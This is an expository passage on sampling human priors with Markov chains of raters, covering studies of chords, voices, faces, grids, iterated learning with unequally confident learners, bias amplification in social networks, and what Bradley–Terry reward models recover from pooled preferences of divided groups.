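Averaging works poorly when there are two good answers. If half the raters set a musical interval to 4 semitones (a semitone is the distance between neighbouring piano keys) and the other half set it to 7, the average is 5.5, which nobody chose and which falls between two keys. A reviewer of the paper by Harrison and colleagues worried that combining answers makes it harder to see the full shape of a distribution and could hide the views of smaller groups. Passing on the most popular region of the slider instead reflects something raters chose, but it still discards the minority's answer.

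Incentives may also have made raters more careful. In every study except the one on speech, raters could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for "quality", which the researchers measured by repeating a few trials and checking whether the answers agreed. Raters did not know that consistency was the measure, but if the promise of a bonus made them concentrate, it reduced the noise in their answers, which determines how widely the chain spreads.

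### The same voices with one rater or many

Harrison and colleagues compared within-rater and across-rater chains only in the speech study. They took three neutral sentences from a female speaker and let raters alter seven features, including speed, pitch and hoarseness, to make the voice sound angry, happy or sad. In the main experiment, each of 110 raters completed two chains alone. All chains began with the original recording, because random starting points often sounded unnatural.

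Sad voices came out slow, hoarse and narrow in pitch. Happy ones were fast and high, and angry ones were fast and low with a falling pitch. New listeners rated how well each voice matched each of the three emotions. After the first pass through the seven features, the intended emotion scored about 0.9 points above the average of the other two, and the gap then stayed roughly level.

Another 57 raters then built chains in which every step came from a different person. The average settings were broadly similar to those from the within-rater chains, and so were the ratings from 153 new listeners. Harrison and colleagues conclude that memory was not a significant problem in this task. That seems right for these chains, because raters alternated between two sentences, so each feature of a given sentence came up again only after 14 trials, and each chain had only three passes.

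The comparison is weaker evidence about whether the raters agreed. If some people think of sadness as slow and others as quiet, averaging over their separate chains can give the same result as a chain that passes between them. The researchers compared average settings and ratings, but the spread within each person's chains would have been more informative. The theory treats individual differences as part of the noise, so we cannot tell from an across-rater chain whether its spread comes from indecision or disagreement.

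### Chords with several peaks

The chord study is the best evidence that a chain shared among strangers can recover a distribution with many peaks. Each chord had three notes, and raters moved the upper two to make it as pleasant as possible. The sliders were continuous, so the notes did not have to match the keys of a piano.

The samples nevertheless clustered at whole numbers of semitones, as in Western tuning. The strongest peaks were at 4 and 7 semitones above the lowest note, which together make a major chord. The distribution dipped at 1 and 6 semitones, intervals that Western listeners usually find harsh. In the follow-up experiment, people rated later samples higher than earlier ones, and rated the five highest peaks of the combined distribution higher still.

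Here each step used one rater's answer, with no averaging, and the chains kept jumping between regions instead of settling on one chord. The sliders limited their routes, because each step could move only one note. A major chord has its upper notes 4 and 7 semitones above the lowest, and another version of it has them at 3 and 8. To get from one to the other, a chain has to pass through 3 and 7, a minor chord, or 4 and 8, a more dissonant one. Many people like minor chords, so chains can easily pass through one. If both intermediate chords had been unpleasant, a chain could have stayed at one version of the major chord for a long time.

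Most raters were from the United States or India. Harrison and colleagues warn that ideas of pleasant harmony differ between cultures, so raters from other countries may not produce the same peaks.

### What the face generator brought with it

For faces, the raters' sliders controlled StyleGAN, a neural network that generates photorealistic images and that its developers had trained on photographs from Flickr. Harrison and colleagues identified ten directions in the network's internal representation that accounted for much of the variation between faces, and gave each its own slider. American raters adjusted the faces to look "attractive", "fun", "intelligent", "serious", "trustworthy" or "youthful", with three chains per word. Five people set each slider, and the computer passed on their average setting.

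One pass through the ten sliders was enough to produce faces that other people rated as good matches, except for "trustworthy", which the chains did not capture well. Later passes made the faces more varied but not much better.

How often a slider chain produces a kind of output depends on how good raters think it is and how much of the generator's slider space it occupies. Suppose two thirds of the slider settings produce white faces and raters judge seriousness without regard to ethnicity. Two thirds of the chain's "serious" faces will then be white, and an observer might mistake this for a stereotype held by the raters.

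To trace such effects, Harrison and colleagues showed 286 people a mixture of 300 training photographs, 600 faces from the generator and 108 faces from the chains, and asked about apparent age, gender, ethnicity, clothing and expression. In the training photographs, women looked slightly younger than 30 and men somewhat older. The gap was wider among the generated faces, which no rater had adjusted. A chain in which raters adjusted faces to look youthful would therefore drift towards women even if the raters did not associate youth with either gender. Men also wore glasses and formal clothes more often, and faces from the "intelligent" chains tended to have both.

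One way to separate the raters' influence from the generator's is to change the raters and keep the generator fixed. In one version with only American raters, all three "intelligent" chains ended with a white man. When an international group, about half of them Indian, repeated the task, the three final faces included a woman and a man who was not white. Three chains are far too few to rule out chance, as the researchers acknowledge. They also tried a generator trained on paintings. Its "intelligent" and "youthful" faces still fit the descriptions but looked like painted portraits.

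Harrison and colleagues advise against using samples from their method to train or tune machine-learning systems, unless the researcher makes clear that the system is for studying stereotypes. They worry that a system could learn a common association, such as the one between glasses and intelligence, as fact. A reviewer asked them to sharpen the warning.

The warning applies most strongly to words like "intelligent" and "trustworthy", because raters cannot tell from a picture whether a person really has those qualities. It applies less to pleasant chords, where the aim is to learn what raters like. But even then, a sample reflects these particular raters and the range of candidates that the sliders could produce.

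### Grids as training data

In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) did use such samples to train AI systems, in order to study how people expect patterns to look. Their candidates were grids of 16 tiles, each in one of two colours. A rater saw a grid with one tile hidden and chose the colour that would make the grid fit "a very simple rule". The next rater saw the completed grid with a different tile hidden. Each choice was a full Gibbs step because it covered both possible colours.

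272 raters built 100 chains, each passing through the 16 tiles 15 times. The samples contained recognisable structures such as lines and letter shapes. In Bayesian terms, they come from a shared prior, which describes the grids that raters expect a simple rule to produce. Kumar and colleagues kept the 500 most frequent grids. With one sample per full pass, the chains produced 1,500 samples, so the retained grids appeared at most three times each on average. This is enough to find typical patterns but gives only a rough estimate of how probable each one is.

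For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network to fill in hidden tiles in the human grids, which it did correctly more than 99% of the time. When they ran it as a Gibbs sampler from random grids, it produced grids with a similar number of red tiles but lacking much of the human grids' structure. Predicting tiles accurately in a finished pattern is evidently not enough to rebuild the pattern from noise, perhaps because a random grid looks unlike anything in the network's training data.

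Next, Kumar and colleagues used the human grids to train an AI agent to play a game in which it had to uncover all the red tiles while revealing as few white ones as possible. People played better on new human grids than on the network's grids. The agent showed the opposite pattern, although it had never trained on the network's grids, so training on samples from the human prior had not given it a human-like prior.

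Agents behaved more like people when they were also trained to predict a numerical summary of people's written descriptions of each grid. One such description mentioned a "U shape". These agents did better on the human grids than on the network's, as people do. Descriptions that merely listed the positions of the red tiles did not have this effect, but summaries based on short computer programs did, provided the programs could reuse larger building blocks.

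Learners with different built-in tendencies can therefore learn different things from the same samples. Kumar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the abstract concepts in the descriptions, and the contrast with the literal lists supports this. But the task was tiny, and an agent counted as "human-like" partly because it did worse on the network's grids, which would not be a goal in most applications.

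### Later chains over images, voices and sentences

Researchers had combined chains with image generators before sliders were introduced. In *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces* (2018), 50 people made over 3,200 binary choices between generated faces to find typical male, female, happy and sad ones. Other people preferred the average faces from these chains to those from a non-adaptive method, even when that method had twice as many trials.

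Binary chains can be fast enough for one person when a neural network guides the proposals. In the 2023 conference paper *Exploring human representations of facial affect by integrating a deep generative model*, Yan, Chater and Sanborn needed fewer than 150 trials to recover one person's idea of a happy or sad face.

The same three researchers have since used within-rater chains to measure how much people differ (*PriorProbe*; Yan, Chater and Sanborn, 2026). Each of 55 people made 1,000 choices, some between two faces for a given emotion and others between two emotions for a given face. A neural network proposed the options, and the researchers reweighted the samples to correct for its influence. They then estimated how readily each person sees each of seven emotions in an ambiguous face.

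They tested these estimates on 65 new faces that the network found hard to classify. On its own, the network predicted a person's answer 24% of the time, against 14% for guessing. Adding that person's estimated prior raised this to 37% and improved predictions for 49 of the 55 people. Adding the group's average prior helped less. Individual differences in this task are therefore large enough to improve predictions, and a chain passed between strangers would have blended them.

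In *Giving Robots a Voice*, van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues (2024) scaled up the slider method, asking 803 people to find a fitting voice for each of 175 pictured robots using eight sliders. Five people set each slider, and the computer passed on their median setting, or their majority choice for the type of sound effect. As judged by a separate group of 142 people, the match between voice and robot improved over the first pass and then levelled off. With one chain per robot and five people per step, the method was closer to searching for a good voice than to sampling the voices people would accept. That suits an engineer who needs one voice, but a single chain cannot show whether a different starting point would have led to a different voice.

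Researchers have also run chains with AI models in place of people. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) gave GPT-4 a colour code with one number missing and asked for the value that best matched a strawberry. Cherep and colleagues found sliders impractical for images, because the models moved back and forth in tiny steps and could judge a setting only after the generator had drawn it. They returned to binary choices, one feature at a time, and ran ten chains of 2,000 choices for each of four models and 23 descriptions. Eyeglasses were the feature most strongly associated with "intelligent". Asking the same models about each feature separately gave flatter results. As with people, these findings describe the generator and the judge together, and the chain cannot find anything the generator cannot draw.

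Free text has no obvious features to adjust with a slider, so in *Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs*, Huang, van Rijn and colleagues (2024) had people write sentences instead. One person read a sentence and named its tone, the next wrote a new sentence in that tone, and a third named the tone of the new sentence. Across 90 chains of 100 steps, 955 people produced 4,500 labelled sentences. Alternating between the two tasks makes a Gibbs sampler over pairs of tones and sentences, provided each answer is a random draw from what people associate with the prompt.

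The most common tone in the human chains was "grateful", at 4% of labels. When GPT-4 ran the same procedure, "excited" made up 25% of labels. The human labels had as much variety as a set of 45 equally common tones, compared with about nine for GPT-4. As in iterated learning, these chains record what people produce, which may differ from what they would choose.

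## An Australian election: when some raters are surer than others

Chains in which people write answers for one another, like the one that labelled conversational tones, are closely related to iterated learning. Researchers use the end of an iterated-learning chain to infer what a group expects, because Griffiths and Kalish proved that these chains converge to the learners' prior. The proof assumes that everyone has the same prior. If some people hold their views more firmly than others, the chain ends up closer to their views, even when everyone contributes equally often.

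### Why the chain returns to a shared prior

As before, p(h) is the shared prior, and each learner draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior. Let p(d|h) be the chance that a learner who holds hypothesis h generates data d, and suppose the next learner knows these chances. If the chain can also get from any hypothesis to any other, then after enough learners the chance that a learner holds h is p(h), whatever the first learner saw.

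Detailed balance, the condition behind the choice chains, gives a short proof. Suppose learners already hold each hypothesis with its prior probability. The flow from h to another hypothesis h′ is then the sum, over all possible data d, of

p(h) · p(d|h) · p(d|h′) · p(h′) / p(d)

The first two factors are the chance that a learner holds h and generates d. The rest is the chance that the next learner adopts h′ after seeing d. Swapping h and h′ leaves every term unchanged, so the flow from h′ to h equals the flow from h to h′, and the prior is a stationary distribution.

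The last factor in the formula's numerator, p(h′), is the next learner's own prior. If it differs from the distribution p(h) already in the chain, the formula is no longer symmetric. Similarly, p(d|h) describes how people actually generate data, while p(d|h′) describes how the next learner believes they do. If the learner is wrong, the chain can move away from the prior even if everyone shares it.

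The amount of data that learners pass on affects how quickly the chain converges, but not the distribution it converges to. In the earlier example with two hypotheses, each signal was right 90% of the time, and the gap between the chain and the prior shrank by 37% with each learner. If the signals were right 99% of the time, the gap would shrink by only 4%, because almost everyone would adopt the previous person's hypothesis.

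### Guessing who is friends with whom

Bravo-Hermsdorff (2023), in *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks*, used the theorem to find out what patterns of connection people expect. More than 1,200 people saw small networks with some of the possible links hidden, and guessed which of those links existed. Depending on the version, the links were friendships between classmates, friendships between coworkers, borders between neighbourhoods or trails between sites in a park. After each guess, a computer hid a new selection of possible links in the completed network and showed it to the next person.

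In all four versions, people expected larger networks to have a smaller share of their possible links. They expected more triangles (where two friends of the same person are also friends with each other) in the social networks than in the spatial ones.

Researchers usually discard the early responses in each chain as burn-in. Bravo-Hermsdorff used both early and late responses, from a total of more than 15,000, and fitted a separate prior for each version and each size of network, taking into account which links each person could see. This uses more of the data, but the analysis directly assumes that people share a prior. Bravo-Hermsdorff does not claim that the assumption holds exactly, and reports that the findings held up under a range of checks. However, the error estimates for each prior come from simulated people who all hold that prior, so they leave out any uncertainty caused by disagreement.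 Each person completed many networks, so the same data could in principle show how much people differ.

### Two kinds of learner in one chain

In 2018, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated chains of learners with different priors in *When extremists win*. Each learner hears ten sentences in an invented language, some of which follow a certain grammatical rule. The learner has to estimate how often the rule applies, then produce ten sentences for the next learner.

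Each learner's prior is a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which has the same effect as having already heard *a* sentences that follow the rule and *b* that break it. Half the learners have a Beta(1, 10) prior, so they expect the rule to apply 9% of the time, and this expectation counts for as much as 11 real sentences. The other half have a Beta(2, 1) prior, so they expect the rule to apply 67% of the time, but this expectation counts for only three sentences.

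Chains made up of a single kind of learner settled at 9% for one kind and 67% for the other, as the theorem predicts. Chains with an equal mix of the two settled at 27%, below the average of 38%.

The figure follows from a short calculation. A learner who hears x rule-following sentences out of ten will, on average, follow the rule at a rate of (a + x)/(a + b + 10). If m is the long-run average rate in the mixed chain, then x averages 10m, and m has to satisfy

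m = ½ · (1 + 10m)/21 + ½ · (2 + 10m)/13

which gives m = 0.267. Putting this back into the two fractions gives the behaviour of each group. The firm learners follow the rule 17.5% of the time, up from 9%, while the others follow it 36% of the time, down from 67%.

Rearranging the equation shows that each learner's influence is proportional to the share of their answer that comes from their prior rather than from what they heard. A firm learner's answer rests on 21 sentences' worth of evidence, of which 11, or 52%, come from the prior. For the other group, the share is 3 out of 13, or 23%. The chain's average is therefore the average of the two groups' expectations, 9% and 67%, weighted by 52 and 23.

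Longer messages make the imbalance worse. The mixed chain settles at 35% with one sentence per learner, when the weights are nearly equal, and at 22% with 100 sentences. If the learners shared a prior, longer messages would only slow the chain down.

Navarro and colleagues are pessimistic about predicting where a mixed chain will settle. They tried weighting each learner by a + b, the strength of the prior, and found that the chain fell slightly short of the weighted average. The calculation above suggests why, since the true weights approach that ratio only when the messages are very long. The average is therefore predictable in this model, but only if we know how firmly each person holds their prior, which is usually part of what the experiment is meant to discover. The average also doesn't reveal the shape of the distribution, which in the simulations looked very little like a mixture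 of the two priors.

### One committed learner in twenty

A small minority can have a large effect if the rest have no strong views. In another simulation, 95% of learners have a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, and 5% have a Beta(100, 1) prior, which strongly favours the rule. The average expectation across the population is 52%, but the chain settles at almost 80%.

This fits the same formula if each learner passes on 100 sentences, which gives 78%. With ten sentences, the formula gives 61%. An unbiased learner who hears 100 sentences bases 98% of the next answer on them, while a committed learner bases only half on what others said. Whatever a committed learner says therefore passes almost unchanged through many unbiased learners.

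The drift is slow. The gap to the final value shrinks by about 4% per learner, so a chain that starts at 50% would reach only 67% after 20 learners. An experimenter who ran chains of that length might see much less distortion than the population would eventually produce.

These learners all draw their estimates at random from the posterior. Navarro and colleagues also tried learners who always pick the most probable value, and the same 5% minority then led to almost complete adoption of the rule within 100 learners. An unbiased learner of this type who hears the rule in 70 sentences out of 100 concludes that the rate is 70%. The learner's prior doesn't pull the estimate back towards the middle, so the minority is the only systematic influence on the rate.

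### Jurors who read the previous vote

A chain can also move off the prior for reasons other than differences between people. Navarro and colleagues imagine a jury of 12 taking a straw poll with a shared notepad. Each juror writes down a vote for the plaintiff or the defendant, tears off the sheet and passes the pad on. The paper is so thin that the next juror can read the imprint of the vote.

Having heard the same evidence, each juror gives the plaintiff a 60% chance of having the better case. But each is unsure of their own judgement and thinks the previous juror may have noticed something, so they treat that juror's vote as new evidence that is right 90% of the time.

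After a vote for the plaintiff, Bayes' rule gives the next juror a belief in the defendant's case of

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.069

After a vote for the defendant, the belief in the plaintiff's case is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.143

Jurors vote at random in proportion to their beliefs, so these are also the chances that the vote changes from one juror to the next. The long-run share of votes for the plaintiff is the chance of switching to the plaintiff divided by the sum of both switching chances, which is 0.143/(0.143 + 0.069), or 67%, even though every juror believes 60%.

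The jurors counted the trial evidence twice, once in their own prior and again through a neighbour whose vote came from the same evidence. In terms of the proof, they are wrong about p(d|h), because they assume that one vote in ten points to the wrong side, while their neighbours write down exactly what they concluded. If jurors wrote down the opposite of their conclusion a tenth of the time, the assumption would be correct and their conclusions would settle at 60%.

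The same arithmetic applied earlier to raters who favour the current candidate in a choice chain. Seeing a vote for an option multiplies a juror's odds of choosing that option by nine, as a bonus for the incumbent would. The jurors' original odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 2.1 to 1 in the long run. If they trusted their neighbours almost completely, the odds would approach 2.25 to 1, the square of the original. Raters who choose between unlabelled candidates without seeing anyone's opinion are less prone to this mistake.

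Double counting also makes the jurors more likely to vote the same way. The chance that all 12 vote for the plaintiff is 27%, compared with 0.2% if they voted independently, and the chance that all 12 vote for the defendant is 7%. Someone who saw only a unanimous vote might think the case was overwhelming, even though no juror was more than mildly convinced by the trial.

Navarro and colleagues then replaced half the jurors with people who ignore the imprint and give the plaintiff a 40% chance. This made the average prior 50%, but the mixed jury settled at 43%, because the independent jurors influence the trusting ones and not the other way round. A reliability of 90% would put the result at 45%. In a conference version of the work, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2017) give the reliability as 95%, which produces 43%.

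### Americans and Australians

Navarro and colleagues tested whether real people differ enough for this to matter. Before the 2016 Australian election, they asked students at a university in Sydney and American online workers who would be prime minister after it. The options were Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, who led the two main parties, and two retired leaders who were not standing, John Howard of Australia and Gordon Brown of Britain.

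One group of 80 divided 100% between the four names. The Australians gave Turnbull 47% and Shorten 35%. The Americans spread their answers almost evenly, from 21% for Shorten to 29% for Howard.

Another 320 people, 196 of them American, received advice before choosing. They imagined a night at a bar with a friend who follows Australian politics closely but has had several drinks. The friend recommended one of the four names, which the computer had picked at random. This gave people reasons both to follow the advice and to ignore it. The Americans followed it 60% of the time, while the Australians mostly chose Turnbull (58% of answers) whatever the friend said.

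The researchers built the chains after collecting the answers, rather than running them live. They drew a random person who had received a given name as advice, recorded that person's answer, and used it as the advice for the next draw. This is a reasonable shortcut because each answer depended only on the advice, not on when the person gave it. It also let the researchers vary the share of Australians from none to all.

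With only Americans in the chain, Brown was the most common answer at 42%, followed by Turnbull at 30%. Turnbull became the most common answer once Australians made up between 10% and 20% of the chain.

That threshold is weaker evidence than it seems, because Turnbull trailed Brown by only 12 points among the Americans. Simply averaging the all-American and all-Australian results would also put him ahead at around 20% Australians. The unequal shifts in the two groups' answers are better evidence. In a chain with 90% Australians, the Americans chose Turnbull 47% of the time and Brown only 24%. The Australians' answers changed much less when Americans joined them.

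The all-American chain is itself a problem for the theorem, because Brown got 42% in the chain but only 23% from Americans who answered directly. Navarro and colleagues suggest that people may have recognised his name from British politics, though that should have affected the direct answers too. People may also have picked the name they thought most likely instead of choosing at random in proportion to their beliefs, which would exaggerate a small preference.

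Chance could account for some of the difference. If the computer divided the Americans evenly, only about 49 received each name, so the measured rate of following a given piece of advice could easily be off by seven percentage points. In a group that mostly repeats what it hears, small errors in these rates have a large effect on the long-run shares. Drawing 100,000 answers from the same 320 people smooths the curves but adds no information about the population.

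Besides knowing less about Australia, the Americans were paid and had an average age of 37, while the Australians were mostly teenagers earning course credit. Still, knowledge is the obvious explanation for who followed the advice, so the Australians' extra influence did no harm here. Americans who deferred to them gave better-informed answers. But a researcher would be badly wrong to take those answers as evidence of what Americans believed beforehand.

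### When the average holds but the spread does not

Unequal confidence does not always move the average. In their last set of simulations, Navarro and colleagues gave each learner its own best guess about some quantity and its own level of confidence. They tried six populations, combining two distributions of opinion (symmetrical around zero or skewed to one side) with three patterns of confidence (the same for everyone, highest at the extremes or highest near the centre).

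In five of the six populations, the chain's average stayed within 0.1 of the population's. The exception was the skewed population in which people with extreme views were also the most confident. There the chain's average moved from 0 to 1.4, a large shift given that the population's beliefs had a standard deviation of 1.9.

The weighting rule from the grammar example explains the pattern. Confident learners pull the average towards themselves, so it shifts only when learners on one side are more confident than those on the other. In a symmetrical population, confident people at opposite ends cancel each other out, and if everyone is equally confident, nobody gets extra weight. Ferdinand and Zuidema had earlier simulated learners with different priors and found no systematic distortion, probably because all the priors were equally strong.

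The spread, however, shrank in all six populations, from a standard deviation of about 2 to between 0.5 and 1.4, because people adjust towards the answers they receive. A chain can therefore get the average right and still make a divided group look united, so using its spread to measure how much variety people expect can understate that variety.

Whether a mixed chain looks trustworthy can also depend on what the researcher measures. In a further simulation, learners sorted eight items, arranged along a line, into two categories. The learners differed in how far they generalised from one item to its neighbours. Mixing them in one chain made little difference to how often neighbouring items shared a category. But it made the categories more unequal in size than the average for the separate chains, and it almost erased the differences between the types of learner. Navarro and colleagues say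 they would not have guessed this. If the same happens with outputs that have several qualities, an accurate result for one quality is little evidence that the results for the others are accurate.

### Keeping the information and removing the bias

The jurors in the thought experiment had all seen the same trial, so they learned nothing new from their neighbours' votes. In practice, other people's judgements usually contain both information and bias. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks* (2023), Hardy, Thompson and colleagues measured both and tested a way to pass on the information without the bias. Their experiments show what happens when real people treat earlier judgements as evidence, but they do not settle the question of unequal confidence, because they concern a bias that everyone in a network shares.

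Raters saw 100 blue and green dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. The true split was always 48 to 52 or closer. Everyone earned a bonus for correct answers. Some raters also earned money for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. This gave them a reason to hope for more dots of that colour but no reason to change their judgement, and people's perception tends to shift towards what they hope for.

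The raters took part in waves of eight. Those in the social conditions learned how many of the previous eight had chosen the majority colour for the same split, while others judged alone. The first experiment had 2,400 raters and eight waves. Each of its networks included people paid for blue and people paid for green, and the computer translated the counts so that everyone appeared to be paid for the same colour as the rater. If a rater paid for green read that six out of eight had chosen green, this meant that six had chosen the colour each of them was paid for.

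As expected, seeing earlier judgements made people more accurate. The share of correct answers rose from 60.4% to 65.4% among raters with no colour bonus, and from 60.8% to 64.6% among those with one. But the raters with a bonus also became more biased. The table shows how often they chose the colour they were paid for, in this experiment and two later ones.

| Experiment | Raters | Judging alone | Seeing earlier judgements | Seeing resampled judgements |
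|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,400 | 56.2% | 61.8% | not tested |
| Second | 2,464 | 54.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Third | 960 | 52.7% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

Hardy and colleagues explain the growth with a model much like the jurors'. The log-odds that a rater chooses green are the sum of the evidence from the dots, the rater's own bias and a term for the earlier votes. In the first experiment, each vote for green above an even split added about 0.23 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.26. If six of the previous eight raters chose green, a rater who would otherwise be undecided chooses it 61% of the time.

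These numbers also explain why the bias grows and then levels off. Near an even split, a lean of ten percentage points in one wave adds about 4.6 points to the lean in the next, on top of the raters' own bias. People who judged alone leaned 6.2 points towards their paid colour. Repeating this effect over many waves gives 6.2 + 2.9 + 1.3 + …, or about 11.6 points in total, close to the 11.8 points measured among raters who saw earlier judgements. The agreement is partly built in, since the estimate of 0.23 comes from the same experiment, and the calculation ignores differences between the images. But it shows how a modest bias can nearly double without anyone becoming much more biased themselves.

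The remedy is to adjust which judgements the next wave sees. A computer first estimates each rater's bias from all of that person's answers. It then gives each judgement a weight:

weight = chance that an average member of the population would make this judgement / chance that this rater would make it

Suppose an average person would call a certain image green half the time, and a rater with a green bias would do so 70% of the time. A green vote from this rater gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and a blue vote gets 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, so a vote against the rater's bias counts more than twice as much as a vote with it. If eight such raters split six to two for green, the weighted share for green is 56% instead of 75%. The computer then draws eight votes at random according to these weights, which can be calculated without knowing the right answer, and shows them to the next rater.

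In the second experiment, every network contained only people paid for the same colour. Resampling removed about four fifths of the extra bias that came from seeing other people's judgements. Accuracy with resampling was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for raters who saw the original votes and 57.4% for those who judged alone. The difference between resampling and the original votes could easily be chance, but a small loss is also possible.

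The third experiment had only two waves. It was closer to a world in which extremists speak more, because the computer passed on votes from strongly biased raters more often than votes from mildly biased ones. Resampling removed nearly three quarters of the extra bias, again with no sign of lost accuracy.

Resampling alone would not repair the mixed chains that Navarro and colleagues studied. It changes only what people hear, while the firm learners in those chains speak no more often than anyone else and gain influence by listening less. A researcher would instead need to estimate how strongly each person responds to what they see, which means fitting a separate prior for each person or group. This is possible if the records include both the evidence a person received and the answer they gave, as in the network study by Bravo-Hermsdorff. Navarro and colleagues mention fitting models to such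 pairs but leave it to future work.

The method also depends on people having opposite biases. In the model, a green bias has the same effect on a judgement as an image with more green dots. The computer could distinguish the two only because half the networks favoured blue, so the biases averaged out across the population. If everyone had favoured green, it would have overestimated the number of green dots, and resampling would not have removed the bias.

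## Two groups of raters and 101 answers: what pooled choices recover

An across-rater chain can badly misrepresent a divided group, even though nobody in a choice chain sees anyone else's opinion, so confident people cannot sway the others. The calculated figures in the hypothetical case below show by how much.

Suppose a prompt has 101 possible answers. Half the raters put 98% of their preference on one answer, A, and spread the other 2% evenly over the remaining 100, or 0.02% each. The other half are indifferent among all 101. Everyone follows the Barker rule with a sharpness of 1, a randomly chosen rater makes each choice, and the computer proposes each answer other than the current one with equal probability.

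### How often the chain visits the favourite

A committed rater who compares A with another answer picks A with probability 0.98/(0.98 + 0.0002), or 99.98%. An indifferent rater picks it half the time. A therefore wins 75% of its comparisons, and comparisons between any two other answers split evenly. Detailed balance holds if the chain spends three times as long at A as at each other answer, so A's share is 3/(3 + 100), or 2.9%. Averaging the two groups' distributions instead gives A half of 98% plus half of 1%, or 49.5%.

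The lengths of the visits to A explain the gap. If every rater were committed, a visit would last about 4,900 steps, and the chain would take about 100 steps to return after leaving. In the mixed chain, indifferent raters make half the choices and abandon A half the time, so a visit lasts only four steps on average. For the chain to return, the computer has to propose A, which has a chance of 1 in 100, and the rater has to accept it, which has a chance of 3 in 4, so returning takes about 133 steps. The committed raters still make half the choices, but mostly between two answers they don't want.

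### A reward model implies the same share

Suppose random raters instead compare random pairs, without a chain, and we fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to their pooled choices. Setting f(A) = 3 and f = 1 for every other answer predicts that A wins 75% of its comparisons and that all other comparisons split 50–50, which matches the pooled choices exactly. When data follow the Bradley–Terry model, maximum likelihood recovers its parameters, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier statistical work. With enough comparisons, the fitted reward for A is therefore ln 3, or 1.1 points, above the others. Turning the scores into a distribution gives A a probability of 3/103, the same 2.9%.

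These comparisons are independent of one another, so the sequence cannot be responsible for the loss. It comes from pooling raters who disagree.

Checking how well the reward model fits would not reveal the problem, because the fit is perfect, which is unusual. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters. It can here only because both groups treat the 100 other answers alike.

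### Why two answers are a special case

With only two answers, the chain recovers the average of the raters' shares. A rater who puts a share p on A and 1 − p on B chooses A with probability p under the Barker rule, so averaging the choices gives the same result as averaging the shares. With more answers, the chance that a rater chooses A over B is A's share divided by the sum of A's and B's shares, and averaging this ratio across raters gives a different result from computing it with the average shares.

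The table keeps the committed raters at 98% for A and changes only the number of other answers.

| Other answers | A's share in the pooled chain | A's share in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 59% | 66% |
| 10 | 23% | 54% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 49% |

A has to beat each rival by a larger margin to keep a 98% share as the number of rivals grows. A committed rater favours A over each rival by 49 to 1 when there is one rival and by 4,900 to 1 when there are 100. But this barely changes the rater's chance of picking A in a comparison, which rises only from 98% to 99.98%. However strongly the committed half prefer A, they cannot push its pooled win rate above 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, so each new rival takes some of the chain's time.

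### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe what a reward model learns when its input leaves out something that affects raters' choices, such as who the rater is or whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They call this missing information hidden context. They prove that the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

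Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, if comparisons are unlimited and every answer can have any score, the best-fitting scores put the answers in the same order as their actual average win rates. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, and at the best fit each answer's predicted rate equals its actual one. If the two rates differed, a small change to the answer's score would improve the fit.

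Among the 101 answers, A has a Borda count of 75% and the others just under 50%, so pooling correctly ranks A first. But the theorem covers only the order, not how far ahead A should be.

Pooling can also get the order wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example with three answers and raters who always choose whichever they value more. Answer *a* has a value of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. Answer *b* has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and *c* has a value of 2 for everyone. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. A 60% majority prefers *a* to each of the others, but 90% prefer *b* to *c*, which gives *b* the highest Borda count. The reward model therefore ranks *b* first, even though *a* has the highest average value.

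In this case, an across-rater chain that proposes each of the other answers equally often spends 43% of its time at *a*, 43% at *b* and 14% at *c*, while the Bradley–Terry fit to the same choices implies about 40%, 46% and 14%. So the chain and the reward model are sure to agree only when the pooled choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, as they do with the 101 answers.

The winner also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. Answer *b* leads because it does well against *c*. If *c* made up less than a quarter of the answers drawn for comparison, *a* would come first, even with everyone's preferences unchanged. Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated how much each group of respondents valued each option, then varied how often the options would appear in comparisons. Changing these frequencies could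 alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. The respondents had not compared pairs, so these results rely on an assumed model of choice.

With text, near-duplicates have a similar effect. A language model may write twenty paraphrases of one answer and only two of another. Halpern and colleagues point out that these counts reflect how developers sampled and filtered the answers as much as what people prefer, but can still change the learned rewards.

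### Telling division from a mild preference

Suppose instead that every rater mildly prefers A to each of the other 100 answers, by 3 to 1. The correct average is then 2.9%. But A again wins 75% of its comparisons, and comparisons between the other answers split evenly, so the pooled data are the same as for the divided population. No method that uses only these data can determine whether the average should be 2.9% or 49.5%.

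Training the language model harder does not help. If the reference model produces all 101 answers equally often, multiplying the rewards by about 4.2 before training would make the trained model produce A 49.5% of the time. But it would do the same for the population with only a mild preference, where the model should produce A 2.9% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which of two answers has the higher average utility (how much raters value an answer on average). Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any continuous model of choice, provided the data do not show which choices came from the same person.

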